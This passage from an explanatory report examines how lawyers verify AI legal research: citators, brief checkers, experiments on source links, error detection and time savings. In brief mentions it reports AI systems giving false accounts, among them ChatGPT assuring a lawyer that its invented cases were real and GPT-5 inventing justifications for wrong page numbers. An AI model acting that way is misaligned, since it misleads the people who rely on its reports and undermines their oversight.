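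Several companies now build citators with AI. Paxton says its citator, which uses no human editors, was 94% accurate on a test of 2,400 examples, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *New Citators from vLex and Paxton* (2024). The test measured only whether the citator correctly identified a case as overturned or upheld. In September 2026, the legal software company Filevine introduced an AI citator together with a hallucination checker, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026).

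Finer labels are harder to assign. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) used 239 of Hellyer's examples to test four models, giving them the paragraphs in which later rulings discussed an earlier case. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with five broad labels, at 79.1% accuracy, and GPT-5-mini with the detailed ones, at 67.7%. But Gemini recognised only 70% of the treatments that had invalidated the earlier case, the ones a lawyer most needs to know about. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A real citator also has to find the later rulings, which the researchers had done for the models.

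A negative label on a case may be correct but concern a different issue from the lawyer's own, so Vanderbilt University Library tells researchers to read the later rulings carefully before relying on the case.

Commercial brief checkers combine several of these checks. A lawyer uploads a draft, and the software extracts the citations, looks them up and shows the citator's flags. Some products also compare quotations with the opinions and suggest relevant authorities that the draft doesn't cite. These suggestions are the closest software comes to checking for omissions, but they depend on search. They can miss a controlling case for the same reasons a research assistant does, so an empty list doesn't prove that the draft is complete.

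LePhantomCite does not test for missing authorities. Neither it nor the tests by Verma and by Demir and Canbaz include a commercial brief checker, so lawyers have no comparable error rates for the products they can buy.

### What a "verified" label covers

A tool might mark a citation as "verified" after only looking up the case. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a check misses. A Qwen model with access to searches for laws and cases wrote research reports on 72 questions of Chinese law. An automated evaluation then scored each citation on whether the source existed, whether the report described it faithfully and whether it supported the claim. In one experiment, the model revised its reports using only a list of the sources that had failed the existence check. In another, it used the results of all three checks.

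| Average score, from 0 to 1 | First draft | Revised after the existence check | Revised after all three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source exists | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Report describes it faithfully | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Source supports the claim | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The existence check removed almost all the invented sources but did not make the rest more accurate. Feedback from all three checks helped more, although part of that gain may have come from using the same evaluation to supply the feedback and grade the revised reports. Both revisions also left the reports with less legal authority. Deleting a doubtful citation can leave a claim without the better source it needs.

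An existence check is still useful because it spares the lawyer the most mechanical part of the work. But she may wrongly take "verified" to mean that somebody has compared the source with the sentence. Suppose a draft contains one invented citation and two misgrounded ones. Suppose also that a lawyer without software checks 60% of the citations, recognises the invented case if she checks it, and recognises 70% of the misgrounded citations she checks. On average, about 1.6 of the three errors would remain.

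Software then removes the invented citation and marks the others as verified. If the lawyer still checks 60% of them, about 1.2 errors remain. If she checks only 30% because of the label, about 1.6 remain, as many as without the software.

These percentages are invented for illustration. Verma warns that checking only whether a case exists may not be enough to catch citations that misrepresent it. His study and the one by Li and colleagues tested models and did not measure whether lawyers check less after seeing such a label.

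## Whether source links help people detect errors

Source links make checking quicker, but they may also make it seem unnecessary. Researchers have so far tested both effects mainly on members of the public.

### Why links might help

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation attached to an AI recommendation improves a person's decision only if it lets her check the recommendation easily. In the paper's example, if software reports only that a maze has a way out, she must solve the maze herself or trust the answer. If the software also draws the path, she can trace it in seconds and reject the answer if the path crosses a wall.

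Fok and Weld support this with 29 results from earlier experiments, checking whether people with AI advice did better than both the people alone and the AI alone. They judged that the explanation let people check the AI's advice in only five cases, and people with AI advice did better in all five. They also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three the AI's recommendation and confidence score were enough to produce a gain without the explanation. The pattern may be weaker than it looks, because Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves and presumably knew the results.

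A quoted source is one of the few kinds of explanation that some researchers expect to help people detect errors, provided that the question is factual and the source is trustworthy. For example, a passage that gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm settles where he was born, and § 355 of the German Civil Code settles how long a customer has to withdraw from a contract.

Many legal questions resemble a harder maze, one with three exits where the question is which exit is nearest. A path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away, so Fok and Weld expect that the software would have to draw the shortest path to each. In the example of the made-to-measure wardrobe, a link to the general right of withdrawal likewise can't show that no exception exists.

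### Why an available source may not be enough

A reader who doesn't open a link knows only that the tool attached one, which is weak evidence that the answer is right. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of its responses, but ranked third for accuracy, at 93.7%. GPT-5 had the second-highest citation rate, 97.8%, but ranked fifth for accuracy, at 85.0%.

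In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue that even a source readers can open may not give them enough to judge an answer. Readers also need to see whether the source supports the specific claim, why the tool chose it and what the tool left out, and they need a way to contest the answer. They apply this argument to the legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested. If such a tool misapplies a real case, a lawyer may have to do substantial legal analysis to detect the error, while the citation makes the answer look well grounded.

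This argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it. It overlaps with that of Fok and Weld, who also accept that checking takes knowledge of the task and that an explanation may make it only somewhat easier. It remains unclear how often a legal citation works like the passage on Einstein's birthplace and how often it works like the path to a single exit. Karnatak and colleagues say that their diagnosis would lose support if representative legal professionals could verify such answers within realistic time limits.

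### The CSIRO experiment

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, compared three kinds of support for checking AI answers. They recruited 162 Americans through Prolific, an online panel, and randomly assigned 54 to each kind. Every participant judged 15 answers drawn from three articles about threatened animals. The answers covered the location of each study, the technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

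On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers asked a language model for plausible but incorrect answers, then edited them to match the style of the correct ones. For example, one article reported that feeding carrion to the predators of the capercaillie, a large grouse, cut nest predation from 53% to 22%. The false answer gave the main finding as a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

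One group could read and search the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a BM25 keyword search ranked closest to the answer. The remaining participants saw only a language model's explanation of the answer.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy of judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
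| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers detected | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |
| Trust in the AI's answers, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The figures for detected and rejected answers follow from the published averages. With 30% of the answers wrong:

**share of wrong answers detected = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6**

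Participants with passages were 28% faster than those with the whole article and reported a lower workload. The small difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Participants with passages rejected more correct answers, which would create extra work for a lawyer but usually do less harm than accepting a wrong one.

Participants with AI explanations were the fastest, but they missed more than half of the wrong answers. This barely lowered their overall accuracy, because they accepted almost all of the right answers, which made up 70% of the total. They were about as confident in their judgments as the other groups. A law firm that measured only speed, confidence and overall accuracy could easily choose AI explanations.

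The study's design put AI explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but instructed that AI to justify the answer. Although it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway, a checker with neutral instructions might have helped more. Still, a lawyer reading one of the justifications that GPT-5 invented for wrong page numbers in Verma's test is in much the same position as these participants.

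The results for passages were weaker when answers were complex. On simple answers, such as a location, the kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy. On answers that were lists or summaries, participants with the whole article were significantly more accurate than those with AI explanations. They were also more accurate than those with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08). Participants with passages accepted fewer of these answers, perhaps because they rejected whatever they could not confirm from three paragraphs. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it matters for lawyers because most legal answers are more like summaries than place names.

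The experiment cannot show whether people would open sources unprompted. Irons and colleagues discarded a participant's results for an article unless she had opened the article and the passages or explanations for at least four of its five answers. The 81% is therefore roughly the share of errors that people recognise once they look at the sources. The number of errors they catch in practice also depends on how often they look.

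### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, left that choice to participants. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and Theta was wrong half the time. It gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both an explanation and links.

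| What came with Theta's answer | Participant right when Theta was right | Participant right when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to follow the AI assistant, Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to follow it when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. This is strong evidence in favour of links, because the experiment varied them at random and measured people's answers as well as their opinions of the assistant.

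But the benefit was modest. A legal research tool normally gives reasons as well as links, so the most relevant comparison is between explanations with and without links. People rejected 17.2% of wrong answers when they saw an explanation alone and 23.1% when it came with links. These figures are low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

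Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't use them. Part of that gap may reflect differences between the people who clicked and those who didn't. People opened a source for a quarter of Theta's wrong answers that came with links, so they both opened a source and answered correctly for only about 9% of those answers.

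Even 37% is low, given that the links led to real and mostly accurate pages. Theta's users had to find the relevant fact on a web page, while the CSIRO participants with passages were shown paragraphs that were likely to be relevant. The questions also differed, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of showing the passage.

Links also made people more confident. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, links raised participants' average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although about two-thirds of those answers were wrong.

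People may check sources more often when they are being observed. In a preliminary study where 16 participants thought aloud while using ChatGPT, the rate of source clicking was 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that thinking aloud can change how people behave.

Contradictions within an answer helped people detect some errors. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil put the country's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which is about half, not two-thirds. People rejected 30.3% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 16.7% of those with consistent explanations. Only three questions produced such contradictions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference. Lawyers can't rely on contradictions either, since the assistant's wrong answer about the wardrobe was consistent.

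Links also seemed to help in more recent experiments on chatbots that analyse data. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations let people inspect the steps of the analysis behind a claim. Participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, with citations than with no explanation.

### When the citations are irrelevant

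*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a citation has to be relevant to inspire trust. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw either no citations, one or five. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the addresses came from other participants' questions and had nothing to do with the answer.

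Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjustment for characteristics such as age and education, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but the increase was 0.27 points smaller when they were irrelevant.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their evidence for this is weak. The net gain was only about 0.13 points, a difference that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. Among answers whose random citations people had checked, average trust was 7.55, no higher than for answers without citations. The experiment provides much stronger evidence that citations in general raise trust than that random ones do.

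Participants hovered over a citation for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and tended to trust those answers less. Checking may have exposed problems, or people may have checked answers they already doubted. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation, which fits their finding that people who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

Nobody graded the chatbot's answers, so the ratings don't show whether people caught errors. A legal citation also gives the reader more information than a bracketed number does. A lawyer who sees *Miranda v. Arizona* beside a statement about same-sex marriage can tell that something is wrong without clicking. But she couldn't tell from the name of *Robers v. United States*, the loan-fraud case that Westlaw's assistant cited, because the case is on the right subject but held the opposite of what the assistant said.

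### Checking in everyday use

Few experiments record whether people check AI answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of how people use AI output. All 18 examine whether people rely on it, but only six examine whether they verify it. People who rely less on a wrong answer may have checked it or just become suspicious.

In studies that record whether people check sources, checking is uncommon. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Most satisfaction scores were still high. The effort of checking may partly explain the low rates. Users interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues,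 2026) valued sources but described the work involved in verifying them.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers from two public collections of real conversations, along with the user's next message after each answer. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that the user could have checked. A language model classified 28.7% of these replies as asking for evidence or confirmation, or disputing the answer.

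Many answers sounded as if they had sources but gave users no link to open. The researchers' software found appeals to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of answers, but written-out web addresses in only 1.33%. The true gap is probably smaller, because only about two-thirds of the detected appeals were genuine in a small manual check, and the public records may not preserve every link that users saw.

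Users were more likely to question answers that contained web addresses. After adjustment for factors such as topic and platform, the odds that a user would ask for evidence rather than move on were 1.73 times as high as for answers without web addresses, and the odds of objecting rather than moving on were 1.86 times as high. Links may encourage scrutiny, but they may also appear more often in conversations where the user is already sceptical.

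These records do not include clicks, so a user who opened every source without mentioning it would count as having accepted the answer. Questions to the chatbot itself also count as checking. Karnatak and colleagues recount that one of the lawyers in *Mata* asked ChatGPT whether its invented cases were real, and ChatGPT said they were.

Users varied widely in how much they scrutinised answers. In the most sceptical tenth of the conversations Biswas and Lin examined, all of which had at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants never clicked a source link, but 45 always did. If lawyers vary as much, an average check rate could hide many who check almost nothing, and the remaining errors would be concentrated in their briefs.

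### From the public to lawyers

None of these experiments recruited lawyers, who know how to read a judicial opinion and have more reason to be careful. A lawyer can face a penalty for citing a false authority, while a participant in the CSIRO experiment had little to lose by missing a false claim about capercaillies. Irons and colleagues suggest that motivated professionals may be less inclined to accept AI explanations, and recommend repeating the experiment with experts.

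But legal errors can be harder to catch than the ones in these experiments. The CSIRO participants had to compare a short factual answer with an article written for the public. A lawyer may have to distinguish a holding from a passing remark, then check whether the holding is still good law. The CSIRO researchers also tested false statements, not omissions like the missing exception in the wardrobe case.

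The links also differ, because Kim and colleagues gave people accurate pages even when Theta was wrong, so a careful reader had a good chance of finding the right answer. The benefit of links should therefore carry over best when a legal assistant has misread a case, such as *Robers*, and worst when its search returned the wrong documents.

Errors were also much more common in the experiments, at 30% of answers in one and 50% in the other. Even Westlaw's assistant may have made errors in only about 4% of its statements.

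### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original evidence, a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

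Experts also show the low-prevalence effect. For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, researchers added test cases to the ordinary breast-screening work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed a larger share of cancers during this work than in a laboratory session where cancer was common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for airport screeners and drivers, and describes the effect as stubborn.

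According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who rarely encounter a target seem to look at fewer objects, decide more quickly that nothing is there, and become less willing to report a target, though they also raise fewer false alarms. These shifts are systematic, so a second reviewer may not correct them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who see the same low rate of targets may make the same mistakes.

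The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Checking a citation is also closer to matching fingerprints than to searching an image. A fingerprint examiner decides whether two samples belong together, and *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* identifies the relative frequency of matches and non-matches as a potential source of error in that work.

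Reliable systems may also discourage people from checking at all. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on automation complacency, in which operators monitor a system less closely as its failures become rarer. A complacent lawyer would check fewer citations, and the low-prevalence effect would make her miss more of the errors in those she did check.

A more accurate tool can still lead to better work, even if the lawyer catches a smaller share of the errors. Suppose Wolfe's figures applied to a lawyer who checks 1,000 citations. If half were wrong, she would miss 35 of the 500 errors. If 1% were wrong, she would miss three of the ten. A lawyer can lose the whole benefit of a smaller improvement if she also checks much less, as in the example of the 40-citation brief.

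Checking less can even be sensible. Fok and Weld object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance because a person cannot know beforehand which answers are right. They would call reliance appropriate when she defers to whichever she can expect to be more accurate, herself or the AI. If she is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, she should defer to it, even though it will occasionally be wrong. But a lawyer can also open the source, and spending a few minutes reading it may be much better than citing a false authority in a court filing.

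The CSIRO results would also have different implications if errors were rare. Suppose that only 4% of the answers had been wrong and participants had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Participants shown AI explanations would have judged about 96% of the answers correctly, compared with 90% for those shown the whole article and 84% for those shown passages. But anyone who accepted every answer would also have scored 96%. Participants shown explanations would still have missed about 59% of the errors, compared with 19% for those shown passages.

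With passages, participants would have rejected about 15 right answers and three wrong ones out of every 100, so most of their objections would have been mistaken. A lawyer who kept finding that she had objected wrongly might well start accepting answers she doubted, much as people in the search experiments became less willing to report a target.

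## Whether checking cancels the time saved

A lawyer who opens every source spends some of the time the assistant was meant to save. Magesh and colleagues warned in 2024 that lawyers had to either check every proposition and citation by hand, which would undercut the gain in efficiency, or use the tools without knowing their risks. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues more generally that as AI makes legal work more efficient, the need to check its output by hand grows to match, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible.

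Yuvaraj teaches law at the University of Auckland. In a short commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls the claim a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review. Ramirez (2025), in *The paradox of the value of verification*, an article for the Spanish bar, writes it as a formula:

**net value of using AI = efficiency gain − verification cost**

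The formula only defines net value, so there is no need to dispute it. The controversial claim is that the verification cost is usually about as large as the gain.

### Yuvaraj's premises, and what links do to them

Yuvaraj argues that users have to check what language models write because the models learn patterns in their training data and have no way to determine whether a statement is true. He extends this argument to tools built for law firms, citing the hallucination rates that Magesh and colleagues found. Retrieval weakens his premise but doesn't remove the need to check. Westlaw's assistant misstated *Robers*, the ruling on loan fraud, even though it had retrieved the right case.

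He also argues that AI tools are opaque because users can't see how the tool got from the question to the answer. A link doesn't show this either, and the model may not have used the source it cites. But a lawyer can read page 642 of *Robers* and see that the answer is wrong without knowing how the model produced it. Opacity is a bigger obstacle when the answer leaves something out, because the links don't show what the search missed.

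Lawyers must not mislead a court, and Yuvaraj concludes that they must therefore "exhaustively verify" anything a model produces. Links to sources do not relax that duty. But the duty may be less absolute than he suggests, because the American Bar Association's guidance, as Williams describes it, lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task.

Yuvaraj adds that important work needs more checking, so AI saves the least time where it could be most valuable. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly reports that checking takes little time in low-stakes work and a great deal in core legal work. Links most directly reduce the time needed to find a source, and do less to reduce the time needed to judge it. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) points out that cited evidence can make some false claims easy to detect, while detecting others takes essentially the same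 expertise as producing the right answer. In the wardrobe example, confirming the 14-day period takes seconds, but ruling out an exception may take much longer.

According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, Yuvaraj thinks software can't do the checking instead, because automated checks may share the flaws of the tools they are checking. The missed errors and false alarms in the LePhantomCite tests partly support him, but a simple lookup can still save a lawyer the time spent confirming that each case exists.

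### Reading that the lawyer would have done anyway

LLRX gives the example of a research job that would take a lawyer ten hours. An AI tool does it for her and returns 25 citations, but she must confirm that each case exists and supports the statement beside it. Checking could take eight hours or more, or at least 19 minutes per citation, which would cancel most of the time saved.

A careful lawyer researching by hand would also read those 25 cases before citing them, so her ten hours already include most of that reading. If the reading takes eight hours either way, the tool can save at most the other two. If links to the right passages cut each check to five minutes, she needs about two hours for all 25 and could save nearly eight. Five minutes will be enough only when the passage is short and the point is clear.

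Only checking that a lawyer would not otherwise have done counts against AI. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on a Canadian legal website, similarly objects that lawyers already verify memos from junior colleagues, and that Yuvaraj offers no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify than cases found in other ways.

A reader with more than 30 years in practice replied that no data were needed, because a lawyer can spend a long time searching for an invented case that she will never find. That argument is good for ChatGPT in 2023 but weaker for a source-grounded assistant whose links open real documents. The reader also said that lawyers have to check for what the AI has left out as much as they check what it has included, which applies to both kinds of tool.

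The critique also claims that many litigators don't read the cases they cite, and copy citations from old filings instead. For a lawyer who does this, using AI and checking it properly might well take longer than her usual method. The extra hours would also make her work better, so they are not simply a drawback of AI.

*Caveat Lector* (2024) recommends that, for a fairer comparison, lawyers weigh the resources needed to verify a generated text against those needed to write it in the traditional way. Neither Yuvaraj's commentary nor the Slaw critique reports measurements for this comparison.

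### When a check is worth its cost

A lawyer who can't check everything with equal care needs some way to decide what to check. Suppose she will rely on a citation unless a check shows that it is wrong. Let p be the probability that it is wrong, d the chance that her check would reveal the error, H the harm if the error gets through, and c the cost of the check. If she doesn't check, her expected loss is p × H. If she does, it is p × (1 − d) × H, plus c. Checking is the better choice when

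**p × d × H > c**

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the harm of $5,000, which is the penalty in *Mata*. The lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, and a check takes ten minutes without a link and two minutes with one. She recognises 70% of the errors she checks. The true error rate is 5% throughout, so each check is really worth $175 (0.05 × 0.7 × $5,000).

| Situation | Error rate she assumes | Value she puts on a check | Cost of the check | Does she check? |
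|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link, correct estimate | 5% | $175 | $50 | Yes |
| No link, estimate too low | 1% | $35 | $50 | No |
| Link, same low estimate | 1% | $35 | $10 | Yes |
| Link that also makes the answer seem safer | 0.2% | $7 | $10 | No |

A lawyer who underestimates the error rate undervalues every check in the same proportion, so she skips checks worth several times their cost. A link can correct this by making checks so cheap that even she finds them worthwhile. But it can make the problem worse if she takes the link itself as evidence that the answer is right. In the last row, she saves $10 by skipping a check worth $175.

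In the early sanctions cases, lawyers often assumed that AI made almost no errors. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that these lawyers repeatedly told courts they had not known AI could fabricate information, or had thought the tool was equivalent to a curated database such as Westlaw. That mistake is easier to make when the assistant is part of Westlaw. Lawyers who rarely check also tend to keep their low estimate of the error rate, because they find few errors and so the tool seems reliable.

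A lawyer may also underestimate the harm a wrong citation can do. It can waste the court's time or cause her client to lose the case, and if she considers only the penalty she might face herself, she will check less than her client would want.

The rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) defines the value of a perfect check as the expected result of acting on the truth minus the expected result of the best action without knowing it. A check is worthless if no finding would change what the lawyer does. Schwartz's search for *Varghese* in *Mata* was worthless in this sense because the result didn't change what he filed.

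For omissions, p is the chance that something important is missing, and c is the time it takes to look for it. Reading the rest of § 312g takes a minute or two, but searching other parts of the law can take hours.

### The Vincent AI trial

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether AI saves time in practice. Upper-level law students completed legal tasks with Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. Vincent grounds its answers in sources, while o1-preview was an early reasoning model, designed to work through a problem before answering. Empirical Economics of AI's dataset catalogue, *Schwarcz AI-Powered Lawyering 2025*, lists 127 students, but *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, published by Clio, the company that now sells Vincent, gives the number as 137.

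The trial ran from 1 October to 4 November 2024, according to its registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024). It used six tasks of the kind that junior lawyers do. The researchers divided the students into three groups and rotated the tools, so each student was assigned two tasks with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI. This let the researchers compare all three conditions on every task. Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, and the students reported how many minutes they took.

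Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. An earlier trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) had found no such improvement with GPT-4, only faster work, as the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology summarises it. The working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* gives separate results for each tool:

| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Better than without AI | Better than without AI, with deeper analysis |
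| Productivity gain in five of the six tasks | About 38% to 115% | 34% to 140% |
| Invented material in the students' work | About as much as without AI | Some hallucinations |

Taken together, the statistically significant productivity gains in the published article range from 50% to 130%. The gains were particularly large for drafting persuasive letters and analysing complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit). The researchers found no significant productivity gain on one of the six tasks.

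Productivity here means the quality score divided by the minutes taken. If quality had stayed the same, a 50% gain would mean that a task took a third less time, and a 130% gain would mean 57% less. Quality rose, so the time savings were probably smaller. The measure can also overstate the value of quick, poor work. A worthless memo that scored 1 after ten minutes would get the same productivity score as a very good one that scored 6 after an hour. The higher quality scores suggest that quick, poor work didn't drive the results.

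The researchers filed the registration on 20 December 2024, more than six weeks after the trial ended, so it doesn't rule out that they chose the outcomes after seeing the data. OpenAI and vLex, which then owned Vincent, provided free access to their tools but no money.

These results count against a strong version of the paradox. The time students spent should include any checking they did, and they still produced better work per minute with AI. But they had no client or judge to answer to, so they may have checked less than a lawyer preparing a court filing would.

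On a task that takes three hours by hand, the published gains would save at most 60 to 102 minutes. By a rough calculation, that leaves time for 12 to 20 extra checks of five minutes each, but only three to five checks of 19 minutes, the figure implied by LLRX's example. Yuvaraj's claim therefore depends heavily on how long a proper check takes, and the trial didn't time the checks separately. Law departments are unlikely to have the answer in their own records. Williams cites a 2026 survey in which 83% of in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their AI spending was working.

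The trial provides even less evidence about oversight. Its registered outcomes don't include how often students opened a source or how many planted errors they caught. The researchers looked for invented material in the finished work, but the amount left there depends on both the tool's mistakes and the students' checks. A student who used Vincent and submitted no invented cases may have removed one or may never have seen one. The trial therefore measured the errors left at the end, but not the check rate or the detection rate in the formula for undetected errors.

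In its marketing for Vincent, vLex also presented the finding about invented material more favorably than the researchers did in their working paper. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) announced that the tool had hallucinated less than the law students in the study, but the researchers' summary describes the amounts as roughly the same.

The results are also two years old and out of date as a guide to particular products. Vincent ran on GPT-4o during the trial, and newer models have replaced both GPT-4o and o1-preview. Better tools could have raised the gains, but the trial can't show whether lawyers now check more or less.

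### What happens when the AI is taken away

A lawyer can catch a subtle mistake only if she understands the law, and relying on AI might weaken that understanding. Four University of Minnesota professors, including Schwarcz, tested this concern in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, published in April 2026. Their study took place in autumn 2025 with about 100 second- and third-year law students and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

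The students played junior lawyers advising on an unfamiliar subject, restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it changes hands. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* quotes the instructions and time limits:

| Task | Time limit | Group with early AI access | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out a legal rule from five sources and summarise it | 75 minutes | Gemini | No AI |
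| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a memo applying the rule to new facts | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise that memo | 20 minutes | Gemini | Gemini |

Students who had used Gemini at the start wrote better summaries in less time, and using it did not reduce their comprehension. They then wrote better memos than the comparison group, even though neither group could use AI for that task. The researchers had expected these students to struggle once they lost Gemini.

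In the American Arbitration Association's podcast episode *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says the advantage on the memo disappeared once the researchers accounted for how well each student had done on the summary. He concludes that AI had helped the students understand the rules, and that they carried this understanding into the next task.

A simpler explanation may be that the students who had used Gemini had better notes, since students could consult their own summaries while writing the memo. Adjusting for summary quality can't separate better understanding from better notes, because both would make the advantage disappear. The multiple-choice test is a better measure of what the students had learned, since they took it without their sources. Its results count against the fear of immediate harm, but it had only six questions.

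The researchers told the students to upload the five sources to Gemini, ask for a summary of the rule, read the sources themselves, check the answer against them and ask follow-up questions. Schwarcz wanted to imitate the proper use of tools such as Westlaw, Lexis and Vincent. The result therefore supports combining AI with careful reading, but provides little evidence about lawyers who skip the reading.

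The trial also made checking unusually easy. The students had every relevant source in a packet they could get through in 75 minutes, so they could not miss a controlling case through a poor search. None of the four tasks asked them to find mistakes in Gemini's answers. The trial shows that students can use AI and still reason well soon afterwards, but it does not show how many of Gemini's errors they would catch.

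When students used Gemini to revise their memos, the weakest memos improved, but many of the strongest became modestly worse. Schwarcz stresses that he can only speculate about the reason, but he suspects that students accepted small wording changes that made their arguments less precise. They were near the end of a tiring three-hour session, had a financial stake in their performance, and had 20 minutes left. If he is right, they relied too heavily on Gemini in a way that source links could not reveal.

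Some of this pattern might have appeared without any AI. Grades depend partly on luck, so the students with the best memos would tend to score somewhat lower the next time, and those with the worst would tend to score higher. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Everyone revised with Gemini, so the trial had no comparison group for measuring the size of this effect.

The professors nevertheless advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or under artificially tight deadlines. That seems sensible, although lawyers under pressure are also the most tempted to use it. Schwarcz still worries about the long term. A three-hour experiment can't show whether lawyers who use AI for years will keep the skills they need to check it.

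### What 18 lawyers would delegate

Lawyers have to verify facts as well as legal research. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*, interviewed 18 lawyers who handle work outside the courts, such as mergers, stock-market listings and contracts. The lawyers checked facts with Chinese services such as Tianyancha, which provides company records. Thirteen had two years of experience or less, so their views may differ from those of senior lawyers.

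They usually begin with the client's aims and the legal rules that apply, which determine which facts they need. They then compare company records, contracts and financial documents, and interview the people involved. Twelve of the 18 called site visits critical, because a visit can reveal things that documents don't.

A missing record is particularly hard to interpret. One lawyer said some public platforms are slow to update, so she can't tell whether information doesn't exist or hasn't appeared yet. Another said shareholders may hide the fact that someone else holds shares for them. In that case, the lawyer would not know who really owned the company even if an AI tool linked to the official shareholder register and quoted it accurately.

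Han and colleagues' interviews give Yuvaraj some support. One lawyer checks an AI tool's interpretation of a regulation by following its citation to the official text and comparing the two. Participants said this kind of backtracking can take longer than verifying the facts by hand, but they were describing their impressions, and the researchers didn't time them.

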